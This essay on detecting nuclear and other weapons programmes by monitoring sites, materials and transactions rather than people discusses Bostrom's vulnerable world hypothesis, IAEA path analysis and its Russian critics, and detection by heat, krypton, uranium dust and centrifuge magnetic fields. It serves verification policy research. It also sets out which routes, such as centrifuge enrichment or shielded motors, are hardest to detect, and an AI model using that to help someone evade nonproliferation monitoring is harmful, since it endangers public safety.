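# Detecting weapons preparation without monitoring people: which projects leave traces and which do not

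## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Detecting weapons preparation means learning that someone is designing, acquiring, producing, assembling or testing a weapon before anyone uses it. States developed most of the methods for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and policy researchers now propose similar ones for very large AI projects. Some methods monitor things, such as buildings, uranium stocks or equipment orders, while others monitor people. Whether monitoring things is enough depends mostly on what the project physically requires.

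Plutonium production at Hanford, in Washington State, was very conspicuous because it heated the Columbia River. The United States built nine reactors beside the river to make material for nuclear weapons. Eight of them were cooled by river water that passed through the reactor once and returned to the river, mostly at 70 to 90 °C. Kannberg (1992), in *Hanford Production Reactor Heat Releases 1951-1971*, put the reactors' combined heat output at 23,501 megawatts at its peak, in December 1964, and estimated that 90 to 97 per cent of Hanford's reactor heat entered the river. By comparison, six large nuclear power stations of the 1970s would together have given off about 15,000 megawatts. In December 1964 the Columbia, one of the largest rivers in the country, was about 1.6 °C warmer below the reactors than above them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Thermal mapping of the Columbia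 River at Hanford* (1967) used three minutes of infrared imaging from a September morning in 1966 to map the paths of the warm plumes, and even the points where water leaking from the reactors' holding basins reached the river underground.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) imagines a history in which a nuclear bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in the right way. Physics happens not to allow this. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group believed to have ever had one. In the imagined history, the builder needs only what an ordinary household has, so no river warms up and an inspector outside the room has nothing to measure.

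Real projects lie between these two, and one project can have steps of both kinds. Anyone judging a project therefore has to ask whether monitoring something other than people would reveal it in time to stop it.

### How Bostrom arrives at monitoring citizens

In the glass-and-battery story, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", surveillance comes late, after milder measures have failed. The physicist Leo Szilard, who in real life thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds the easy method and convinces the American government of the danger. The government first tries secrecy and closes the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists guess the secret, and scientists abroad discover it independently. The government then tries to remove the ingredients. Factories can stop making glass, but pieces of it lie scattered across the landscape, people hide their batteries before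 the police arrive, and no society can realistically give up metal. By the time several cities have been destroyed, the authorities are using paid informants, raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring.

The general claim behind the story is the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

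The default condition has three features. The most important for detection is *limited capacity for preventive policing*. No existing state has surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group on its territory to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Murders, for example, still happen in well-run countries. The other two features are weak global governance and a wide range of human motives, including those of a few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

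A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, the world might not count as vulnerable, because most cities would probably escape. The world would count as vulnerable if the same group could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release.

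Threatening punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which is more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion, and only a few of them need to succeed. He therefore turns to *preventive policing*, his term for stopping forbidden acts before they happen, with extremely high reliability and even against people whom no penalty deters. For a Type-1 vulnerability with ubiquitous materials, this means that states must monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing. The most extreme form he describes is a sensor that everybody must wear.

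Bostrom regards restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure as an excellent defence against some threats, but he argues that it fails when the ingredients are needed in too many places in the economy or are already everywhere when someone discovers the dangerous use. Glass, metal and batteries fit that description, unlike plutonium. The case for watching everyone therefore rests on projects whose ingredients are all common, and it is much weaker for a project that needs even one thing that is rare, large or hard to make.

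Bostrom also does not claim to have shown that such a project is coming. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he does not say whether stronger surveillance would be good on balance. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making small groups more dangerous. He had not seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also worried that extreme and unlikely scenarios make a poor basis for policy, since equally extreme ones could be used to justify less government power. The missing trend is a good answer to the claim that the world has been moving steadily towards easy nukes, but a weaker answer to Bostrom, because the danger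 he describes could come from a single discovery, with no earlier trend in the data.

Bostrom also lists measures short of universal surveillance that would give partial protection, most of them in biology. They include better tracking of key materials and equipment, background checks on staff in certain laboratories, and stricter know-your-customer rules for suppliers. He warns that these would cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time. This matters less for someone judging a single project than for Bostrom, who wants a general ability to survive any discovery. A measure that covers only some scenarios is adequate if it covers the project being judged.

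### Three questions about feasibility

Even intensive surveillance of citizens would not catch everything. According to Bostrom, how much it could catch depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the actions are, and whether an observer can tell them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. Bostrom is writing about watching people, but the same three factors apply to watching a factory or a shipment.

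How long a project takes determines how quickly a monitor must work. A monthly inspection is useless against one of Bostrom's variants, a weapon that anyone can make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Against the five-person team that needs a year, monthly inspections give a monitor about a dozen chances. Hanford would have given a monitor more. According to NOAA, the federal ocean and atmosphere agency, the US government turned to the site in 1943, and the first reactor began operating in 1944, during the rush of a world war. The plutonium reactors then heated the river for more than two decades.

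How observable an activity is depends as much on the instrument as on the activity itself. Infrared images picked out Hanford's plumes easily. A pair of thermometers, one upstream and one downstream, would have done much worse in some seasons. In months of high flow, the river's natural heat gain along that stretch often exceeded 20,000 megawatts, slightly more than the average output of all the reactors together in December 1964, their peak month. The effect also weakened downstream. Kannberg reported that the river had lost, on average, about 65 per cent of the added heat by the time it reached the Oregon border. An observable effect of an activity, such as heat, gas, radiation, a purchase or electricity use, is a *signature* only if it helps to tell that activity from others. A signature's strength can depend on how the effect is measured, as it did with the reactors' heat, which was easier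 to distinguish in infrared images of the plumes than in the river's average temperature.

Some signatures have very few innocent explanations. Radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, for example, is hard to mistake for waste from a civilian industry. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* describes how American scientists found evidence in rainwater of the first Soviet atomic test, which the Soviet Union had carried out in 1949 without announcing it. A test counts as preparation because it comes before any use of the weapon, but the debris appears only once the country has a working bomb.

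The last question, whether the activity looks different from permitted behaviour, depends on whether the materials, machines and skills involved are *dual-use*, meaning that they have both lawful and weapons uses. Eight of Hanford's reactors existed solely to produce nuclear materials, but the ninth, N Reactor, also supplied steam to a power station from 1966. Warm water downstream of such a plant is good evidence of a reactor, but an inspector would need some further signature to establish what the reactor is for. The glass-and-battery bomb is much harder to distinguish from lawful activity. Somebody mending a lamp handles the same things as somebody building the weapon, so an observer who saw every movement might still have to know what the person intended. The rarer real projects are among people mending lamps, the more innocent people any alarm will flag.

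Any one of these is enough for a project to escape. It may be slow and distinctive but take place entirely in a notebook. It may be visible but look exactly like ordinary trade. Or it may be visible and distinctive but finish before anyone responds.

### What there is to watch

Every form of monitoring has an *object*, the thing someone watches. Objects fall into five broad kinds, and Allied intelligence officers provided early examples of several when they searched for a German atomic bomb in the Second World War.

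| Object of monitoring | What the monitor records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Buildings, heat, gases or waste at a site | Allied air reconnaissance of the Joachimsthal uranium mines, which judged output by the size of the waste heaps |
| Material or device | Where it is and how much of it there is | The 1944 search, with a Geiger counter, that found 31 tons of Belgian uranium in a French arsenal |
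| Transaction | Who ordered, paid for or shipped what | A supplier's check on a customer who orders laboratory equipment |
| Machine | What it does while it runs | A meter that records how much electricity it draws |
| Person | Where someone goes, what they say, whom they meet | The lists of German scientists that Allied officers compiled |

The two ends of the table are easy to classify. A photograph of a waste heap contains almost nothing about any individual miner, while a file on a physicist is almost entirely about one person. Transactions and machines are harder to place. A supplier keeps a purchase record to track goods, and an investigator may want it only to learn where a rare material went, but it includes the buyer's name. Enough of these records together form a file on what particular people have been doing, most of them lawfully. Whether this still counts as watching goods depends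 on who may search the records, and whether they search by product or by name.

A power meter raises the same difficulty, even though it records no names. At a large industrial site, its readings reflect the use of furnaces, pumps or computers, and an unexplained load may be the trace an inspector is looking for. In a home, the same measurement shows when people get up, when they cook and when the house is empty. A method that seems harmless at a factory can therefore become surveillance of private life when the project is small enough to fit in a flat.

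Monitoring people also varies widely in how many people it covers. Several of Bostrom's narrower measures monitor the staff of certain biological laboratories. This is intrusive for them, but they are a small group who chose the job, and nobody else is monitored. The monitoring can be this narrow because the dangerous work requires that kind of laboratory.

Such a bottleneck is a *choke point*, a step that a project cannot avoid and that passes through few places or suppliers. Glass is not a choke point for the imaginary bomb because, although every builder needs it, it is everywhere, and watching it would mean watching everyone. A rare instrument sold by a single firm is not a choke point either if the project can do without it. Policy can sometimes create a choke point. Bostrom's example is DNA synthesis, the making of genetic material to order. If anybody can buy a synthesis machine, synthesis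 can happen wherever there is a machine. If a small number of closely monitored companies provide synthesis as a service instead, all orders pass through those companies. Lawful researchers then lose the freedom to own a machine, and the companies hold records of what they order.

People who prefer decentralised defences to a powerful central watcher rest their hopes on protecting the likely targets, and on defending and watching choke points instead of the population. Watching choke points can only work against a given project if one exists and the project reaches it early enough for someone to act.

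## Breaking a project into steps and finding those that must leave a trace

To find out whether a project has a choke point, an assessor has to list every step it requires. For a weapon, the steps are usually, in order, design, acquisition of materials, production, assembly, testing and delivery (moving the finished weapon to its target). Builders can often carry out a step in more than one way, so the list branches. Each complete path from the first step to the last is a route.

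Nuclear inspectors call this kind of step-by-step breakdown *acquisition path analysis*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, has used such analyses since the 1980s. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), analysts work out the technically plausible ways a country could obtain material suitable for a bomb, divide each into steps, and set inspectors the objective of detecting every step.

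The IAEA's worked example is a country that has declared two facilities, a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. On one path, the country diverts uranium from the plant, makes it into reactor targets at a secret site, irradiates them in the declared reactor to produce plutonium, and separates the plutonium in secret. Inspectors already visit the plant and the reactor, so they could detect the diversion or the irradiation with their own instruments. To detect the target-making or the separation, they would first have to find where the country was doing it.

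The analysis stops once the country has the material, before any work to turn it into a weapon. Analysts need to know what the country's plants could do, but not what anyone is planning or whether the country intends to follow any path. This makes the method well suited to monitoring without watching people.

### Four questions for each step

An assessor can ask four questions about each step of any project, nuclear or not, starting with whether the step is necessary and then applying Bostrom's three factors:

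1. *Is it unavoidable?* Monitoring an optional step catches only the builders who happen to take it.
2. *Does anything leave the building or pass through another party?* Heat, waste gas, a delivery, a payment or a worker who talks would all count. Otherwise the monitor has to be in the room.
3. *Is that thing rare among lawful activities?*
4. *Does the step last long enough for someone to act?*

A step that gets four yeses is worth monitoring, especially if it is also a choke point.

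Monitoring one step is enough if the step is easy to detect and every route to the weapon includes it. Suppose a project has six steps, five of which leave no trace, and a monitor has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the sixth in time. The monitor then has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the project in time. By comparison, three steps with a 30 per cent chance of detection each would give about 66 per cent together (1 − 0.7³), and only if hiding one step does not also hide the others.

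Suppose there is a second route to the same weapon, on which the monitor has no chance of detecting the work. A builder who knows both routes and can manage either will take the second, so even excellent coverage of the first will not detect that builder. A monitoring system is only as good as its coverage of the worst-covered route the builder can take. Routes beyond the builder's ability don't count, so a route that needs a national laboratory is irrelevant when the builders are five people in a garage. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA’s State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) models the paths as a network. With such a network, an assessor can check whether any path from start to finish avoids every monitored point.

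The check fails if the diagram omits a route. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković is optimistic about drawing such maps, even for technologies that do not exist yet. He argues that engineers develop every technology in discrete steps and can usually explain each step in terms of established or neighbouring technologies. He concedes that critics could reply that an unpredicted invention probably had only weak connections to existing knowledge. Judging one known project requires a much smaller map than Ćirković's, but omitting a route is just as serious.

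### The nuclear chain

Design need not leave a trace, since it can happen on paper. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a few young physicists designed a bomb from public sources.

Acquiring uranium is more visible. According to the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), reconnaissance satellites can easily identify uranium mines and mills, and a secret programme would need 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium a year to make material for roughly ten bombs. But a mine is not distinctive evidence of a weapons programme, because countries also mine uranium for power stations. The National Academies suggested making countries declare the location of their mines. An undeclared mine would then be suspicious in itself, so a rule can make a trace distinctive even when the activity is ordinary.

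Nuclear monitoring has the most to detect in the production of *fissile material*, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing it the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. In MIT News' *Explained* (2018), Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, described this step as a major operation that takes people and time and can leave clues, including heat and escaping gases. He said that all international efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on stopping it.

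The size of the workforce can also help reveal a weapons project. South Africa's secret programme, which built six bombs, reportedly employed about 1,000 people in total and no more than 300 at any one time. The National Academies thought that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people for a completely clandestine programme, and one defector could expose it. Relying on defectors means using information about people, but it does not require watching the population.

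Anyone starting from natural uranium has to produce fissile material, either by making plutonium in a reactor or by enriching the uranium. Reactors are hard to hide. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, fit in buildings that look like any other factory. A country that can build centrifuges does not need a reactor, so a monitor who is good at finding reactors but poor at finding centrifuges has only a poor chance of detecting its project.

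Production usually passes the fourth question. The National Academies reviewed the known nuclear weapons programmes up to 2005 and concluded that American intelligence had identified key production facilities before each country made a bomb or a significant amount of material. That is a good record, but it cannot include programmes that nobody discovered. The warnings came at very different stages. Wood and his co-authors recount that Iran's centrifuge programme had been under way in secret for more than 15 years when Iran confirmed in 2003 that it was building two plants. The National Academies count Iran as a success because the programme was still discovered well before the country had a weapon.

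A civilian centrifuge plant can fail the fourth question even with inspectors inside it. Wood and colleagues explain that a plant designed to make reactor fuel could begin producing weapons-grade uranium within days. Even if inspectors noticed promptly, governments might not have time to respond.

Assembly is unavoidable, but it leaves almost nothing for an outsider to observe. Kemp told MIT News that once a country has enough fissile material, it can assemble the device in an office building, an underground facility or even a big kitchen, and detection becomes nearly impossible. The National Academies reached much the same view, but described the possible sites as "almost any large building". Monitoring therefore has to find the project before the fissile material is ready.

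The remaining steps come too late to change this. A nuclear test is conspicuous, but a country can skip it, as the United States did with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Delivery is unavoidable, but finished weapons are small and give few outward signs of their presence.

Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb does badly on every question. The builder already owns the ingredients, so doesn't need to buy anything, and millions of other people buy batteries too. Arranging the three objects is unavoidable, but it happens in private and takes too little time for anyone to intervene. The final assembly of a real nuclear bomb is also nearly invisible, but its builder can be caught because they first have to obtain fissile material.

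### Mistakes in drawing up the list

Weapons programmes have usually taken some steps that they could have skipped. Pantex, the American weapon assembly plant, has distinctive cells built to withstand an accidental explosion and contain the plutonium. A satellite analyst might reasonably look for similar cells elsewhere, but the National Academies point out that a state could do without them if it accepted more danger to its workers and a greater risk of theft. Assessors should therefore ask whether a reckless builder would still take each step.

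The scale of past plants is just as misleading. Gaseous diffusion, the older method of enriching uranium, used hundreds or thousands of large compressors and drew about 10,000 watts per square metre of plant. Wood and his co-authors put a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to an average food services building. Enrichment is still an unavoidable step, but its signature has nearly gone, and an analyst who had learned to recognise it from diffusion plants would be looking for a power density about sixty times too high.

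An assessor can also start the chain in the wrong place. Somebody who steals or buys finished fissile material skips production, the step that leaves most of the clues. The National Academies acknowledge that an outside source of material would remove the need for "telltale production facilities", but they leave theft and transfer out of their analysis. They assume that any significant theft would come to light, and that a transfer would only move the problem to the supplying country, provided that country faced equivalent monitoring. These assumptions are sensible for designing a treaty that covers everyone, but much less safe for judging a single project when monitoring is uneven.

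The accounts would not necessarily reveal a loss either. The United States officially estimates that it has produced or acquired 2.8 tons more plutonium than the total it holds in stockpiles and believes it has used up or thrown away. The National Academies attribute the gap to errors in measurement and record-keeping and to poor estimates of production and waste. Gaps like this make it hard to detect a small loss from the accounts alone, so an assessor has to list theft as a separate route and ask who guards the stores.

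Buying equipment shortens the route to a weapon, but the project still has to carry out production. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, which spared them some of the development work. The sales also meant that each project had an outside supplier, and somebody might discover the transactions between them.

### How the IAEA uses path analysis, and why Russia objects

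The IAEA traditionally based its inspections on the type of facility, so similar plants got similar inspections in every country with the same type of agreement. Under its *state-level concept*, it now increasingly considers each country's nuclear activities as a whole and uses path analysis to decide how often and how intensively to inspect.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out the current procedure. Analysts estimate how long a country would need to complete each path, and class the path as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). To make the estimates consistent, experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret facility with standard processing times. Short paths and those involving the most sensitive material or processes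 get higher detection goals. Each step then gets its own target, chosen so that the path meets its goal. Pathfinder, a software tool described in *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026), calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection needed to meet the targets.

Targeting steps better does not have to increase monitoring. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the refined method to 45 countries, and for almost all of them the expected number of yearly inspections and similar visits stayed the same or fell.

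Russia has persistently criticized the state-level concept. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that Russia in particular had been raising questions about information from third parties at IAEA board meetings since 2012. *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014) is the fullest statement of the objections. Berdennikov argued that the old system left little room for politics because the amount of nuclear material and the type of facility determined the inspections. Once IAEA staff can vary inspections from country to country, he argued, they could come under pressure to punish some governments and reward others.

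Berdennikov also objected to the factors that staff consider. One is a country's nuclear fuel cycle and "related technical capabilities", which he thought vague enough to cover almost anything. He thought two others, the country's cooperation with the IAEA and the IAEA's past experience there, depended on the staff's own opinions. He accepted that the IAEA may use all relevant information, but warned that interested governments spread false allegations and that intelligence services might try to turn the inspectorate into one of their branches. He wanted the IAEA to disclose the origin of any outside information it used and defend it openly before its Board of Governors.

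The IAEA answered in 2014 that path analysis is a technical method that does not judge intentions, and that the factors are based on facts and apply consistently to all countries. It also said that the overwhelming majority of its information comes from countries themselves and its own inspections, and that it checks the rest. In 2025 it added that staff can "differentiate between States without discrimination" because it bases its goals on a country's technical capabilities, its legal agreement and the conclusions already drawn about it.

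Russia remains unconvinced by the country-by-country approaches. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, the Russian delegate's speech at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calls them "merely an experiment" until the Board receives a comprehensive report and decides on it. Russian experts nevertheless helped define the model facility.

The IAEA's answer is more convincing about the paths than about the evidence. Two analysts who start from the same plants and the same standard times should arrive at similar paths, whatever they think of the government concerned. But the IAEA may need an outside tip to know where to look for secret steps. Kemp said that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme came from traditional intelligence, not IAEA inspections. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that the agency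 cannot independently verify intelligence. It can use a tip to ask questions, but it needs further evidence before it acts.

Berdennikov's demand for disclosure would make false accusations harder, but might also deter governments from sharing true information that could expose their sources. The National Academies considered whether the United States would request an inspection if its evidence came from a sensitive source. They thought the United States could offer corroborating evidence instead, and use commercial satellite photographs to show inspectors where to go.

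## Finding nuclear production from heat, gases and radiation

How easily a monitor can detect fissile material production depends largely on the material. A reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year gives off more than 20 megawatts of heat. A centrifuge plant that enriches one bomb's worth of uranium a year can run on about 0.2 megawatts of electricity and releases almost no gas, so methods that work well for detecting reactors are of little use for finding it.

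### Heat from a plutonium reactor

The same reaction produces a reactor's heat and its plutonium. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases energy and two or three neutrons. One of those neutrons has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. Atoms of uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorb some of the others and turn into plutonium within days. A reactor built to make plutonium produces a little less than one atom of it for every atom it splits.

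A reactor's heat is a rough measure of the plutonium it makes. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*, splitting one kilogram of fissile material releases as much energy as 18,000 tons of high explosive. That is about 870 megawatt-days (a megawatt-day is one megawatt sustained for a day). As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat.

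The IAEA allows 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb, including losses in manufacture. To make that much in a year, a reactor would need an average power of:

8,000 grams ÷ 365 days ≈ 22 grams a day ≈ 22 megawatts

If the reactor ran for only 80 per cent of the year, it would need to produce about 27 megawatts while running. A smaller reactor could make the same amount more slowly, but it would still release about 8,000 megawatt-days of heat in total, and a monitor would have longer to detect it.

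Twenty-two megawatts is about a thousandth of Hanford's peak output. That much heat, mixed into the whole Columbia River, would raise its temperature by less than 0.002 °C, too little for a downstream thermometer to distinguish from changes caused by the weather. Infrared images can still show the hot water where it enters a river or the sea, as they did at Hanford, and satellites can take such images. Ordinary photographs can also show vapour rising from cooling towers. The Panel concluded that reactors are readily detected. Kemp told MIT News that a country could try to hide the heat, but that doing so would not be simple.

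Inspectors cannot tell from heat what a reactor is for, so they also track the used fuel from declared reactors to check that nobody removes any. They also cannot use heat to detect a reactor before it starts up.

### Krypton from plutonium separation

Reprocessing is the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is intensely radioactive. A bomb-maker who wants that plutonium has to carry out this step. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) explains that a reprocessing plant lacks a reactor's obvious visual and thermal signatures. Analysts might recognise the thick walls of a purpose-built plant during construction, but a converted industrial building could look like any other.

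Reprocessing releases a distinctive gas, krypton-85, which forms in the fuel alongside the plutonium and escapes when workers cut the fuel open. It reacts with almost nothing, so ordinary filters don't stop it and rain doesn't wash it out of the air. Its half-life is about 11 years, so it also lasts long enough to travel. Equipment to capture krypton exists, but Schoeppner judged it costly, untried at this scale and prone to accidental releases.

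Radioactive xenon is another gas from the same fuel, but it is no use for detecting reprocessing. Its isotopes have half-lives of a few days or less, so they decay before anyone opens the fuel. Radioactive xenon in the air can come from a running reactor, a nuclear test or the production of medical isotopes. American aircraft sampled the air over Germany for it towards the end of the Second World War.

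British and American intelligence services soon began measuring krypton. In the 1950s, British Canberra aircraft flew over the Soviet Union and collected air in pressurised bottles for laboratories to analyse. In the 1980s, independent American scientists estimated the Soviet Union's total plutonium production from published measurements of krypton in the northern hemisphere. They subtracted the krypton from American plants, corrected for decay, and attributed most of the remainder to Soviet plants. The method worked because few countries were reprocessing. Decades of further reprocessing, much of it civilian, have since raised the background level, so a small new source is now harder to distinguish.

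Two trials near small plants give an idea of the *detection threshold*, the smallest project that a method can reliably find. Between 1995 and 2001, a Japanese institute in Tsukuba measured krypton 60 kilometres from the Tokai pilot plant. The larger peaks in its measurements matched the plant's recorded releases, and it found none during the three years when the plant was closed. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculated from these data that the Tsukuba station would very probably have detected the separation of 8 kilograms of plutonium over any period from 1 to 190 days. If the work took longer, the gas would be too dilute to detect reliably. The Panel set the alarm level high enough to rule out almost all false alarms.

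Tokai was a good place for a trial because no other reprocessing plant was running in the region. Karlsruhe, in Germany, was harder because krypton from large French and British plants kept drifting in. Researchers took weekly air samples there between 1985 and 1988, while the pilot plant was separating about 4 kilograms of plutonium a week. Within a kilometre of the fence, they detected the reprocessing 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 70 per cent at 5 kilometres, 40 per cent at 39 kilometres, and 15 per cent at a station 130 kilometres away in the opposite wind direction. Up to 5 per cent of the detections came when the plant had released nothing.

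Measuring krypton is therefore a good way to check whether a known plant is running. Schoeppner calculated that two or three stations downwind would be enough to verify a shutdown at Dimona in Israel or Yongbyon in North Korea. Russia and the United States seem to have tried something like this in the 1990s, when Russian intelligence installed CIA detection equipment in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang. According to Schoeppner, people commonly assume that the equipment measured krypton.

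Searching for a secret plant takes much more effort when its location is unknown. Schoeppner estimated that 50 air samples a day, taken at random places across 10 million square kilometres (roughly the size of the United States or China), would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a substantial operation. If the plant separated only one or two bombs' worth a year, the chance would fall to about 50 per cent. Restoring it to 90 per cent would take about 150 samples, because if 50 samples miss the plant half the time, three independent sets of 50 all miss it about one time in eight.

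Large civilian plants emit krypton whether or not anyone is stealing plutonium. Such a plant may separate around 10 tons of plutonium a year, with a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent, or 100 kilograms. That is twelve times the IAEA's figure for one bomb. Air samples are too imprecise to show whether plutonium has been stolen, so detecting theft requires inspectors and instruments inside the plant.

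### Why centrifuges are harder to find

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to 90 per cent or more. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units* (SWU). The electricity and floor space a plant needs depend on how many SWU it produces and how efficiently its machines work.

Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, considered a plant with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani design. Each machine produces about 5 separative work units (SWU) a year and draws about 200 watts. The plant would produce 5,000 SWU a year and draw 200 kilowatts, about as much as 160 average American homes. Making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium, roughly enough for one first-generation bomb, takes about 4,750 SWU, so the plant could make enough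 for about one bomb a year.

Gaseous diffusion needs about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the same output would take 12.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.4 megawatts. This is seven times what the P-2 plant uses. Habib put efficient centrifuges at about 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a twenty-fifth as much as diffusion.

A load of 1.4 megawatts would not stand out at an industrial site either. Diffusion plants were conspicuous mainly for their size, since each stage separates very little and a plant needs a great many of them. Centrifuges can work in small numbers. Habib's plant would occupy about 500 square metres. Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, allows twice as much space per machine, so a plant of 1,000 centrifuges would cover about two and a half basketball courts. Neither size would help an analyst identify the plant in a satellite photograph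 of a city.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials compared how well existing methods could detect each step from outside:

| Step | Ordinary satellite images | Thermal satellite images | Air sampling near the site | Air sampling across a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a plutonium reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing | No | No | Yes | Large plants only |
| Converting uranium into gas for enrichment | No | No | Yes | Large plants only (modelled) |
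| Enriching by gaseous diffusion | Yes | Yes | Likely (modelled) | No |
| Enriching by centrifuge | No | No | Unlikely | No |

The plutonium route requires a reactor, which every method in the table can detect. The most detectable step on the centrifuge route is conversion, and even detecting that usually requires a detector near the right site. The centrifuge route also does not require unusual skill. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries may now be technically able to make nuclear weapons, despite efforts to control the technology.

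### Leaks, motors and dust

Centrifuges enrich uranium hexafluoride gas. If some leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles of uranyl fluoride. These particles are much better evidence than uranium alone, because dust everywhere contains natural uranium, while uranyl fluoride comes only from uranium processing.

Centrifuge plants are hard to detect from their emissions because so little uranium escapes. The gas inside a centrifuge is below atmospheric pressure, so when a pipe cracks, air leaks in. The large German plant at Gronau released the equivalent of 2 grams of natural uranium a year, and most of that came from local air that the plant had drawn in and blown out again. The uranium concentration at the fence was no higher than the regional background.

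Conversion plants, which make the gas, work at higher pressure and leak more. The Panel estimated that a modern one would lose about 20 grams, or three parts in a million, while processing the roughly 6 tons of natural uranium needed for one bomb. In 2007 nobody had built a detector specifically for uranyl fluoride, so the Panel could not say how far away such a leak would be detectable. Kemp told MIT News in 2018 that he still hoped to develop one. He imagined placing cheap, solar-powered boxes across a country, each with a fan, a sensor and a tamper-proof seal. After an alarm, analysts would use weather records to trace the particles back to a few buildings, and inspectors would ask to go inside.

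Habib studied whether centrifuges could be detected by the magnetic field of the electric motors that spin them. The main background noise at the field's frequencies comes from lightning around the world. Habib tested the model on a small computer fan, whose field weakened with almost exactly the cube of the distance, as expected. For 1,000 unshielded P-2 centrifuges, the model gave a detection range of 0.5 to 3 kilometres.

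A larger plant would not be detectable from much further away. The motors do not run in step, so ten times as many machines produce a field only about three times as strong. Because the field falls with the cube of distance, this extends the range by less than half. Habib estimated a range of 2.1 kilometres for 1,000 machines at a quiet location, and 3.1 kilometres for 10,000. Metal around the motors could cut the range to a few hundred metres or less. A magnetic detector might therefore help someone choose between neighbouring buildings, but its range is too short for searching a province.

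Dust is the most useful evidence once inspectors are inside. They wipe surfaces with cloths, a method called swipe sampling, and send the cloths to laboratories. *Review of Methods and Instruments for Determining Undeclared Nuclear Materials and Activities* (Piksaikin, Pshakin and Roshchenko, 2006) distinguishes bulk analysis, which measures a whole sample together, from particle analysis, which examines single specks. A speck of highly enriched uranium can reveal enrichment even when far more natural uranium surrounds it. Laboratories can sometimes estimate when the material was made. The particles may come from an undeclared site elsewhere, carried in on workers or second-hand equipment.

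All of this requires access to a relevant building. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that IAEA safeguards largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which was discovered in 1991. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, including to sites they have not declared as nuclear.

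### Why there is no detection network

Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear programmes from signals in the environment. He blamed high costs, detector limits, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how strong the signals would be. He thought research could improve detection, but because of the countermeasures he expected long-term verification of nuclear agreements to rely on other methods.

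The cost of an air-monitoring network depends heavily on how far away each station can detect a plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that an automatic station costs about $1 million, plus $100,000 to $500,000 a year to run. Tripling the detection range would cut the number of stations needed to a ninth, so better sensors could save a great deal of money. But centrifuge plants release very little material to detect at any distance.

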